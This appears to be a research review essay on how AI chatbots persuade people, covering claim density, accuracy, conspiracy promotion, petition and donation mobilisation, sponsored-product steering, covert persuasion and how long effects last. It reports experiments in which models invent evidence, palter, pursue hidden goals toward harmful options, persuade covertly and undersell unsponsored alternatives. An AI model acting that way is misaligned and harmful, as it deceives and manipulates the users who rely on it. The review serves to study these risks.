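*Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025), a journal article by Catapano and her colleagues, suggests another reason why more arguments may not help. In one experiment, 369 people saw an Instagram post that gave three or nine reasons to try a brand of coffee. Nine reasons made the writer seem more expert but also more biased, and people were no more interested in trying the coffee. The same happened when people read ten glowing restaurant reviews by one person instead of a single review. The article describes the impression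 of bias as one of persuasive intent.

A chatbot may escape some of that suspicion because chatbots routinely give long answers, whereas most people expect a restaurant customer to leave only one review, so a second looks odd. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive, although the experiments on rebutting conspiracy theories had found no detectable loss from doing so. The chatbot in the newer study made about two claims per message, nearly three times the average in the *Science* experiments. Its persuasive instructions were the same, so the most likely explanation is that newer models make more claims.

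### True claims, false claims and readers who can't tell

In the contest with expert humans, people mostly didn't notice when claims were false, though a reader who weighs claims might be expected to. Hackenburg and colleagues had an automated system check the claims against web sources. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with persuasion and with the feeling of having learned a lot. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims (an R² of 0.89 against 0.75).

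Someone can think hard about a claim and still be unable to check it. Suppose a model generates the claim that a congestion charge cut childhood asthma by a third in another city. A careful reader will see that this is highly relevant and shift their view accordingly, whether or not the model made it up. The results show that readers can't check a model's facts during a conversation, but not that they respond only to the number of claims and ignore what those claims would imply.

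Prior knowledge seems to let people resist false claims. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with a partner, usually a language model. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% of the questions right. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, so the accurate model had no advantage. Models arguing for true answers did better than those arguing for false ones only when people were already very confident of their own answer.

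Jones and colleagues also tested a bare hint, in which the assistant named an answer, right or wrong, without discussing it. Conversations were substantially more persuasive than hints, so people were doing more than deferring to the assistant's answer, and something else in the conversation, such as reasons, made a difference. The study also found two correlations that point in opposite directions. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success, which fits the view that models exploit shared biases. But people high in need for cognition resisted best, as we would expect if careful thinking gives some protection against bad arguments.

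If readers can't tell true claims from false ones, pushing a model to be persuasive does little to keep it accurate. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims accurate overall, but a smaller share in the most persuasive settings.

| Comparison | Less persuasive setting | More persuasive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o, other strategies and information strategy | 78% accurate | 62% accurate |
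| GPT-4.5 in the third experiment, other strategies and information strategy | 82% accurate | 72% accurate |
| Average setting and the most persuasive combination of settings | 84% accurate | 70% accurate |

Post-training that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Using a reward model to pick persuasive replies lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

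Falsehoods could have caused the extra persuasion, or they could be a by-product of the demand for more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the by-product explanation. After they controlled for the total number of claims, settings with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. They also told one Llama model to use fabricated information, and it was 0.7 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information strategy, a difference that could be due to chance. That test was limited, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A plausible explanation for the by-product is that a model asked for more and more facts runs out of those it can state accurately and starts adding inaccurate ones.

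### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

A harder test is whether a model can persuade people of something the evidence is against. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either for or against it. Starting with undecided people made the comparison fair, because belief had about as much room to rise as to fall. The researchers checked the theories in the first three of their four experiments and rated 91% false and 2% true.

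The table shows how far belief moved in the intended direction on a scale from 0 to 100. The models had permission to lie except in rows marked otherwise.

| Model | Promoting the theory | Rebutting it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
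| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |

When permitted to lie, models were about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at rebutting them. One participant's confidence that the government sprays trails from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation in which GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. In the first experiment, people who talked to the promoting model also rated its arguments as stronger than the rebutting model's and said it gave them more new information.

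Truth did have some advantage, as rebuttals more often produced very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard a rebuttal moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for the theory. After the researchers revealed that the model had misled people, another copy of it rebutted the false claims, and belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had been 99% confident about the aircraft trails ended at 10%.

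People were also reluctant to repeat what they had just come to believe. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social-media post and said how likely they would be to share it. After a rebuttal, the proportion who would have posted in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok promoted the theory, it rose by about 9 points, narrowly missing statistical significance, and the rise with Gemini was smaller. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about making possibly false claims in public. If so, a model can strengthen someone's belief in a theory without making them confident enough to endorse it publicly.

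The estimated gap between hearing a theory promoted and hearing it rebutted was 17.5 points for the least persuadable quarter of people and 39.1 for the most persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI more tended to change more in both directions, and those who used it frequently tended to change less. Age, religiosity and politics were not reliably linked to susceptibility.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success in promoting theories by about two thirds and left its rebuttals almost as effective as before. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it argued for the theory, it had only 64% of the effect it had when it could lie. The remaining effect came largely from paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. For example, a model can mention a real government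 experiment from the 1950s and let the reader assume that a similar one is going on today.

Even without any instruction to be accurate, GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average.

### When number and content come apart

The conspiracy experiments also provide one of the better tests of whether readers merely respond to the number of claims. The models made 12.6 substantive, checkable claims per conversation when GPT-4o could lie and 12.0 when it had to be accurate. If the number were doing the work, promoting a theory should have been nearly as effective under the accuracy rule. (These counts average the promoting and rebutting conversations, so a larger drop in the promoting ones is possible. An accurate model may also have hedged more.)

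This can be reconciled with the finding that true and false claims are equally persuasive. Readers may judge what a claim would prove without being able to judge whether it is true. An invented confession by an official would be much stronger evidence of a plot than a true but ambiguous coincidence. Preventing a model from lying would therefore remove its strongest material, even though readers don't spot the lies. This explanation would also account for why more lying doesn't always make a model more persuasive. Gemini's claims in favour of the theories were false more than twice as often as Claude's, yet Gemini was, if anything, less persuasive.

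The debaters apparently persuaded people more per claim than the models did. After coaching, they made 54% more claims, an increase of 1.6, which implies about 4.6 claims per conversation. The constrained models made about 12 and only tied with them. If each doubling of claims were worth 2.6 points whoever made them, the models should have won by more than 3 points. The debaters may have picked better claims, explained them better, or had some human advantage that counting claims doesn't measure.

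The concise model in *Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, also counts against the idea that readers respond to the number of claims, because it made about a third fewer claims with no detectable loss of persuasion. It had each person's reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, so it could go straight to the evidence against them. In the British experiments, most models had to find out what mattered to a person during the conversation, and raising many points may have been the best way to do that.

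In the *Science* experiments, the social-proof strategy and Grok-3 were also less persuasive than their number of claims would predict, which suggests that readers were not simply counting claims.

People who are paying less attention could still take the shortcut. Participants in the British contest typically spent 14 minutes typing replies to their partner, and most of the Americans had picked a theory that interested them, so they were more like the students who might have to sit the exam than those for whom it was ten years away. Someone who scrolls past a long, fact-filled post about a tax they have never thought about is more like the students whose exam was distant, and may well be impressed by its length alone.

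## Whether the same mechanism moves people to act

People often agree with a cause and do nothing about it. Someone can believe that old woodland deserves protection and still close the page when a petition asks for an email address. The facts that persuade someone to agree may not be what gets them to sign.

Most of the evidence on how models persuade concerns opinions. Kobi Hackenburg led the *Science* experiments and the contest with expert humans. In Falling Walls' interview *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg says press coverage of this research has explained that AI persuasion works through "informational density rather than psychological manipulation". Experiments by Hackenburg's team suggest that this may be true of opinions but not of actions.

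### Signing a real petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. The first, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants, and the second, in March 2026, had 9,950. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of eight real petitions from organisations such as the Woodland Trust, Liberty and Save the Children. The causes included protecting trees, opposing facial recognition and letting asylum seekers work.

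Participants rated their support for the petition and the organisation on seven-point scales, then talked for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral subject such as recycling. Everyone could then sign the petition, but people counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and clicked a button.

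The table shows how much the persuasive conversations changed what people did.

| Outcome | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Let the petition's organisation have money that could have gone elsewhere | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of their own bonus donated | +4.9 pp | Not measured |
| Clicks made to earn money for the organisation, out of 100 | +2.3 | Not measured |

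The extra clicks came partly from the petition on child poverty, and without it the difference could be due to chance. The other effects were more robust.

In the second study, the conversations affected opinions less than signing. They raised support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations and the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points, which is at least 0.39 standard deviations because a yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. Even if support and signing were perfectly correlated, a rise of 0.15 standard deviations in support would predict a rise of only about 7.5 percentage points in signing (0.15 × 0.5). This rough calculation suggests that most of the extra signatures did not come from people liking the petition more.

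### Changing minds and gathering signatures

If changing people's opinions is what gets them to act, the conversations that change the most minds should also produce the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this in the first study by comparing 15 combinations of five models and three kinds of instruction: to give facts about the issue, to give facts about the organisation, or to follow one of 200 randomly chosen prompts. The correlation between a combination's effect on support and its effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasive strategies in the second study, it was 0.18.

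Neither figure shows that the two effects are unrelated. With 15 data points, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.55. With only eight, the range is wider. In the first study, the kinds of instruction also hardly differed in their effect on signing (about 12 points for facts about the issue and 13 for the random prompts), which left little variation for a correlation to detect.

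The results for learning are more informative. The more people said they had learned from a type of conversation, the more it raised their support for the petition, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two studies. The correlations between learning and the effect on signing were −0.15 and −0.16. Even with only 15 data points, a link to signing as strong as the link to support is very unlikely, because the upper end of the range for the signing correlations is about 0.4. The researchers planned this test in advance only for the second study, which showed the same pattern as the first.

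Hackenburg and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing persuasion from mobilisation. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who already did. Someone who already rates the tree petition 7 out of 7 can't rate it any higher, but she can still sign it. A sceptic who moves from 2 to 4 may reasonably still not sign. The researchers' checks suggest that the upper limit of the scale does not fully explain this pattern, though the comparison was exploratory.

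More evidence about trees therefore addresses a doubt that supporters don't have. They may just not have got round to signing, or they may think that one more name won't matter.

### Eight ways to ask for a signature

The second study compared eight strategies, most of them from psychological research on how to get people to act. The last column of the table gives an invented line that a model might write for the tree petition.

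| Strategy | What the model tries to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Stir empathy or outrage with vivid images and injustices | "Picture the oak your children climb, felled in a morning." |
| Implementation intentions | Get the person to plan when, where and how they will act | "When the petition opens after this chat, will you fill it in straight away?" |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | "You're clearly not someone who only talks about nature." |
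| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from a shared value to a stated intention and then a pledge | "We agree that old woods matter. Would you put your name to that?" |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | "How would you feel if the wood were gone by spring?" |
| Information on the issue | Give new facts and expert findings about the cause | "An old oak can support more than 2,000 species." |
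| Information on impact | Give evidence of what one person's action achieves | "The last petition like this one stopped a felling plan." |
| All combined | Pick freely from the other seven | Any of the above |

All eight strategies raised the signing rate. The combined strategy raised it most, by 23.7 percentage points, followed by implementation intentions (21.2) and commitment escalation (20.6). Information on the issue, one of the best strategies for changing opinions, raised it least, by 16.2 points. The remaining four averaged about 19 points.

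With about 1,000 people per strategy, two strategies have to differ by roughly 4 points for the difference to be unlikely to be chance. The combined strategy therefore clearly beat information on the issue, but its lead over implementation intentions could easily be chance.

These results count against the view that models persuade with facts, but less than the ranking suggests. Information on the issue still had about four fifths of the average effect of the other strategies, and one of those also consists of facts, about whether a signature achieves anything. That matters to someone deciding whether to sign, and information on the issue doesn't settle it. A defender of the view could therefore say that opinions and actions depend on different facts. But this doesn't explain why planning and commitment, which need hardly any facts, did at least as well as most of the alternatives.

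Unlike *Just the Facts*, the petition studies did not test a version without facts. A model told to stir emotions could still mention how many trees a council had felled. The studies show that concentrating on facts about the issue is not the best way to get signatures, but they leave open how many signatures a model could get without using any facts.

Even the weakest of the eight strategies produced about two thirds of the effect of the strongest, which suggests that they worked partly through something they had in common. Every persuasive conversation spent several minutes on the cause and was aimed at getting a signature, while the control group talked about something else. Attention to the cause and a direct request may therefore account for much of the effect. Researchers could test this with a chatbot that describes the petition and asks the person to sign but makes no argument.

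### Whether psychological tactics add anything

Several of the eight strategies use psychological tendencies to influence people. Commitment escalation relies on the wish to be consistent, and anticipated regret relies on a feeling that a model could evoke as easily for a bad cause as for a good one. Implementation intentions are harder to classify, because helping people plan what they already want to do hardly exploits them. The petition results therefore give some support to the idea that models can use shared biases to get people to act, but the advantage over facts was only a few points.

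Other experiments found no clear advantage in telling a model to use manipulative cues. In Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini, Akbulut and colleagues also asked people to sign a petition on a policy they had either discussed with the model or read about on one-sided cards. More people were willing to sign after talking to either version of the model than after reading the cards, but the version told to use manipulative cues did not clearly outperform the other. The same was true when people chose whether to stake a real bonus on an investment strategy. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less action as well as less change of opinion, though this too is only a correlation.

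Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found something similar when 233 people made hypothetical decisions. One chatbot had a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option, and another had the same kind of goal plus a list of established psychological tactics. In financial scenarios, people shifted to a harmful option about 60% of the time with either chatbot, far more often than with a neutral one. In emotional scenarios, such as how to handle a conflict, they did so 42.3% of the time without the tactics, 41.5% with them and 12.8% with the neutral chatbot. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the tactics, and a model with a hidden goal may use some of them without being told to.

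### Raising money for Save the Children

The contest between models and expert humans included a test with real money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from the same fundraising firm, AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes. Their opponent, Claude Opus 4.6, was told to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. After a text conversation of about ten minutes, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. A control group talked about a non-political subject instead.

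| Persuader | People | Increase in the share of the bonus donated (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6 pp (1.5 to 11.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3 pp (16.6 to 26.0) |

The model raised about 21 pence more per person than the control conversation, over three times the canvassers' 7 pence. The exact multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' effect is imprecisely estimated, but the model's lead of 14.7 pence is not in doubt. The model persuaded more people to give and got more from those who gave.

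It is unclear whether facts about impact explain Claude's lead over the canvassers in donations. Claude and the canvassers differed in much besides strategy, and the experiment didn't test Claude with different instructions. In the contest over opinions, slowing the models down and shortening their replies removed their lead over coached debaters. Nobody tried this with donations, so Claude's lead there could also come from the speed and length of its replies, or from making a better request.

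Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the mechanism by asking people to rate their partner on 14 statements, two for each of the seven individual strategies in the petition study. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all 14. The largest gaps were for implementation intentions (15.0 points out of 100) and commitment escalation (12.6). The gap was smaller for information on impact (10.3), the only strategy Claude had been told to use.

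Claude may have helped people plan and commit without being asked to. But people who had just found a conversation convincing may also have rated it highly on everything. The researchers raise this possibility, which is consistent with people also rating Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. When one partner is rated higher in every category, it is hard to tell from the ratings which category mattered.

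In the petition study, people tended to rate each strategy highest on its own mechanism, so they noticed, for example, when a model was getting them to imagine regret. But noticing a tactic doesn't show that the tactic made them act. A correlation between a rating and a donation doesn't show this either. In the experiment in *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), each extra point of trust in a chatbot was associated with €0.97 more for its charity, while people who reported stronger arousal about the cause gave slightly less. Trust may have led people to give, or generous people may be more trusting.

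### Choosing a book

Shopping allows a different test, because researchers can make a model promote products that have no special merit. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the books each person saw to be "sponsored".

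| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one |
|---|---|
| Top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the rate at which people chose sponsored books by 34 percentage points over placement alone. The sponsored books were on average no better than the rest, so their merits can't explain the gap, whereas a model arguing for a policy may succeed because there are good reasons for the policy. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, and the labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose.

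Salvi and colleagues then had three language models search the conversations for 11 tactics and compared how often the chatbots used each one for sponsored and unsponsored books. The strongest predictor of a person choosing a sponsored book was the chatbot adding caveats and warnings to the unsponsored ones. When it did this for every unsponsored book and no sponsored book, the person was 20.9 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book than when it treated both kinds alike. The next strongest predictors were describing the unsponsored books in a flat, perfunctory way (18.9 points) and tying the sponsored book to tastes the person had mentioned (11.8 points). The chatbots almost always praised the sponsored books, so the researchers couldn't tell whether praise helped.

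These are correlations, since the chatbots chose their own tactics. Someone who talks at length about favourite novels gives the chatbot more details to use in its pitch and may also be keener to take its advice. The instruction to hide the persuasion provides slightly better evidence, because the researchers assigned it at random. It made the chatbots undersell the alternatives much less and personalise about half as much, and sponsored choices fell by 20.5 points. Differences in the tactics accounted statistically for 57% of that fall.

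If the correlations are causal, the chatbots persuaded largely by controlling what people learned about the other options. The facts view does not describe this use of information. A shopper can weigh every description carefully and still choose badly because the chatbot described only one book properly. The personalisation result also fits the idea that products leave more room for tailoring than policies do.

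The chatbots changed which book people picked but did not detectably make them value it more. When participants could swap their book for $1, between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the choices of people who had been steered reflected real conviction. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5 in 100 people in the persuasion conditions changed their minds and took the money.

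### Small stakes and paid attention

People gave up little by taking any of these actions. A signature takes a minute and brings some unwanted email, the donations came from a bonus that people had only just received, and most readers would be content with any of several novels. Almost any competent appeal may be enough to move people who are nearly indifferent, which would explain why such different strategies had similar effects on signing. The choice of strategy might matter far more for persuading people to vote for another party, get vaccinated or give every month. No experiment has yet compared these strategies on actions like those.

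The participants were also paid to talk to the model. If a campaign got only one in a hundred of the people it contacted to have the same conversation, a gain of 19.7 percentage points would shrink to about 0.2 points when averaged over everyone contacted. In Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the chatbot had to wait for natural openings in people's everyday use, and opinions barely moved.

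People who choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot probably sympathise with its cause already. Few of them would need persuading, so the campaign might gain more from helping them act than from giving them more facts.

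## Whether the effects last and appear in everyday use

In most experiments so far, researchers paid people to talk to an AI model and asked for their opinion again minutes later. Whether the effects last for months and appear in ordinary use matters to anyone who wants to win an election, and it is also evidence about how the arguments persuade. According to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions that people reach by weighing arguments last longer than those based on cues such as an expert's title. An AI model that had found a powerful way to exploit readers' psychology also shouldn't need much of their attention, since an appeal to authority fits into one sentence, while a case built from thirty facts takes several minutes to read.

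### What is left after weeks or months

Several teams have surveyed participants' opinions again at a later date. The table includes a pilot experiment by Velez and colleagues in which a chatbot told people only about social media's positive effects on mental health, without disclosing the slant, while a comparison group got a balanced account.

| Persuader and subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the first effect left |
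|---|---|---|
| AI on British policies (*Science* experiments) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| AI on conspiracy theories (2024 experiments) | 2 months | No clear decline |
| AI on social media (pilot) | 3 weeks | 58% |
| AI on social media (pilot) | 9 weeks | 16% (within the range of chance) |
| AI on British policies (contest with experts) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Humans on British policies (contest with experts) | 5 to 10 months | 5% (within the range of chance) |

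Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up, with participants from their contest between models and expert humans. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, talking to a model had initially moved opinions by 12.9 percentage points, and 1.9 points of that remained (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). For human persuaders, the effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). Participants who had been asked to donate to Save the Children got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the conversations with Claude nor those with canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

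Most of the effect seems to fade within weeks, while a small part lasts. In the contest, 14% of the models' effect remained after at least five months, whereas less than 1% would remain after five months if an effect shrank to 39% of its size every month. This comparison is rough because the 14% and 39% figures come from different experiments with different models.

The small part that lasted is useful evidence because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, people who were just telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would be unlikely to keep doing so months later. They also considered whether the models' long, fast replies had worked by leaving people no time to think of objections. Opinions formed that way should fade faster than those formed in slower conversations with humans, and the models' effects did not fade faster. But the estimate for humans is too imprecise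 to settle the matter. If the humans had also kept 14% of their effect, about 1 point would have remained, which is well within the interval.

If models persuade with facts, that can explain why part of the effect fades and part lasts, since people forget some facts, remember others and hear the other side's case in the meantime. If models exploit shared biases, the fading is easy to explain but the lasting part is harder, though someone might remember their new position after forgetting the confident tone that led them to it. If models exploit individual susceptibilities, it is hard to predict how long the effect will last, because a parent's fear for a child, for example, could keep influencing the parent for years.

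The conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand look like the best example of evidence changing beliefs for the long term. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, reports that belief fell by about 20% and that the reduction persisted two months later. However, someone who gives up a theory about the moon landing may rarely meet new arguments for it, whereas someone persuaded to support a tax will soon hear from its opponents. The difference in durability could come from what people heard afterwards rather than from how they changed their minds.

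In the social-media pilot, the belief that lasted best was about the state of the evidence. Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful dropped by 0.19 standard deviations at first and was still 0.10 lower eight weeks later. By then, there was no detectable effect on whether people thought social media did more good than harm. Perhaps people remember a claim for longer than they hold the opinion it supported. (Velez and colleagues did not register this analysis in advance, and with five questions and seven surveys some differences will be chance.)

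Researchers could learn more about how AI-generated arguments persuade by measuring how long the effects last. They could randomly assign people to a conversation full of facts or one full of stories and flattery, choose versions with equal immediate effects, and compare how much of each effect remains after a month.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 registered voters, about three quarters of them from California. Participants used it for four weeks before the experiment began. Those who already had a favourite AI could bring a document it had written about their preferences and past conversations. For the next eight weeks, in August and September 2026, the researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations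 a week, on any subject.

The topic was universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and it is easy to bring up when someone mentions jobs, money or automation. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The first used an ordinary chatbot throughout. The second used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the person's existing view of basic income, in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation and only where the subject came up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then, in the final survey, had a single conversation with a different chatbot that openly argued against their view.

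| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (17 to 25) |
| Felt that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, in standard deviations | +0.13 | +1.55 |
| Felt that it was biased, in standard deviations | +0.12 | +1.28 |

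One open conversation moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert hints, and weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of the hints was building up. Models' persuasiveness doesn't depend on hiding the attempt. The open conversation worked even though people could plainly see that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and disclosing the AI's aim made no detectable difference in *Just the Facts*.

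People with the covert chatbot used it about as much as the others did, but were slightly less willing to recommend it or to keep using it (by 0.11 standard deviations in each case). A company could have its chatbot raise the subject more often, but then more people would notice. In May 2025, when Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, the press soon reported it.

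### Too few exchanges or too weak a message

A tiny average effect could mean that covert persuasion doesn't work on people, or that it hardly ever reached them.

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Exposure was so low after five weeks that the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even with these changes, the chatbot argued its assigned side in an average of only 1.2 conversations per person over the whole period.

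Velez and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing the effect by the share of people the arguments reached. Being in the covert group raised the chance of having at least one conversation with a persuasive argument by 51 percentage points. If the secret instructions affected only those people, the effect on them was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. Adjusting for low exposure therefore roughly doubles the estimated effect, but the open conversation was still five times as effective.

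Some of that remaining gap is probably due to timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but a covert remark could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to mention basic income in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure. These people were not a random group, so they may differ in other ways. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as the effects in the *Science* experiments, about 0.14 of its 0.36 standard deviations would remain after a month. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later that would have measured this, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

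By either estimate, a covert remark was roughly two fifths to half as effective as an open conversation, after accounting for timing. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. These calculations are too rough to rely on, but they suggest that the covert arguments were weak mainly because they were few, brief and soon forgotten.

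The researchers are more pessimistic about how well covert persuasion works, partly because more exposure did not seem to increase its effect. They used people's conversations from before the experiment to predict how often the chatbot would find an opportunity to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. I think this is weak evidence. If each conversation had the same effect, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which the experiment could easily have missed.

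The models could produce larger effects. In a separate test of the same two models, one conversation about basic income moved people by 0.82 standard deviations when they talked to Claude Sonnet 5 and by 0.56 when they talked to DeepSeek V3.2. In the social-media pilot, where the researchers paid people to discuss the subject, a chatbot that hid its aim had an effect of 0.17, five times that of the eight weeks of hints.

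These results are what we would expect if models persuade with facts and arguments, because one or two sentences contain few of either. They fit poorly with the idea that models have hidden and powerful ways to influence people. Users knew the chatbot and had come to trust it a little more over the first month, and it often had a description of the user from another AI, so a powerful technique should have had some effect. But the chatbot was instructed to argue for or against basic income in passing, not to flatter users or look for their fears, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about what a chatbot that tried to exploit people could do.

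### Attention as the limit

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, 2026). An estimate Simon cites from Zhongren Chen and colleagues supports this view. It puts the cost of persuading one voter with a language model at $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Generating the text costs almost nothing, so the saving would be far larger than a quarter to a half if reaching people were also free.

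Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the experimental results do not carry over to the real world. Participants have agreed to read long messages and may not hold their views strongly. Outside experiments, Tadepalli finds no sign of AI changing minds on a large scale. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterm elections in the United States. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost heavily. Polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas successful Republican persuasion should have led polls to underestimate Republicans.

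I find the argument about attention much stronger than the one about election results. An advertisement with AI-generated pictures is still an advertisement, so its effect is little evidence of what a conversation can do. Polls can be off by four points for many reasons, and an error that large could easily hide a half-point gain from AI. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. That shows that hardly anyone paid attention to the posts, but not whether the few who read them believed them.

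The campaigns that used chatbots to text voters are a better test because those chatbots did hold conversations. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that a person usually writes the first message and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Vector Political, a company that sells the service, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Tadepalli cites a campaign where only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

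Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and a long exchange wins over one person in five, as the open conversation about basic income did. That rate is generous, because a vote is harder to change than an opinion on an unfamiliar policy. With Vector Political's figures, 500 to 2,000 people would have a long exchange and 100 to 400 would change their minds. With Tadepalli's figures, about 35 to 70 would change their minds. Either result could decide a very close local race but would be too small to notice in a national one.

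Nobody has measured how many votes these chatbots changed, and persuasion was often not the aim. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, who used chatbots to make voters feel "seen and listened to". A poor election result for such a candidate is weak evidence about how persuasive the chatbot was.

One reply to Simon and Tadepalli is that people already give chatbots their attention. Hundreds of millions talk to one every week, and some bring up politics unprompted. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for a week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. With so many users, even these small shares represent a lot of people, and someone who asks a chatbot how to vote is listening to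 the answer. But Velez and colleagues note that people who raise politics are likely to be the most engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

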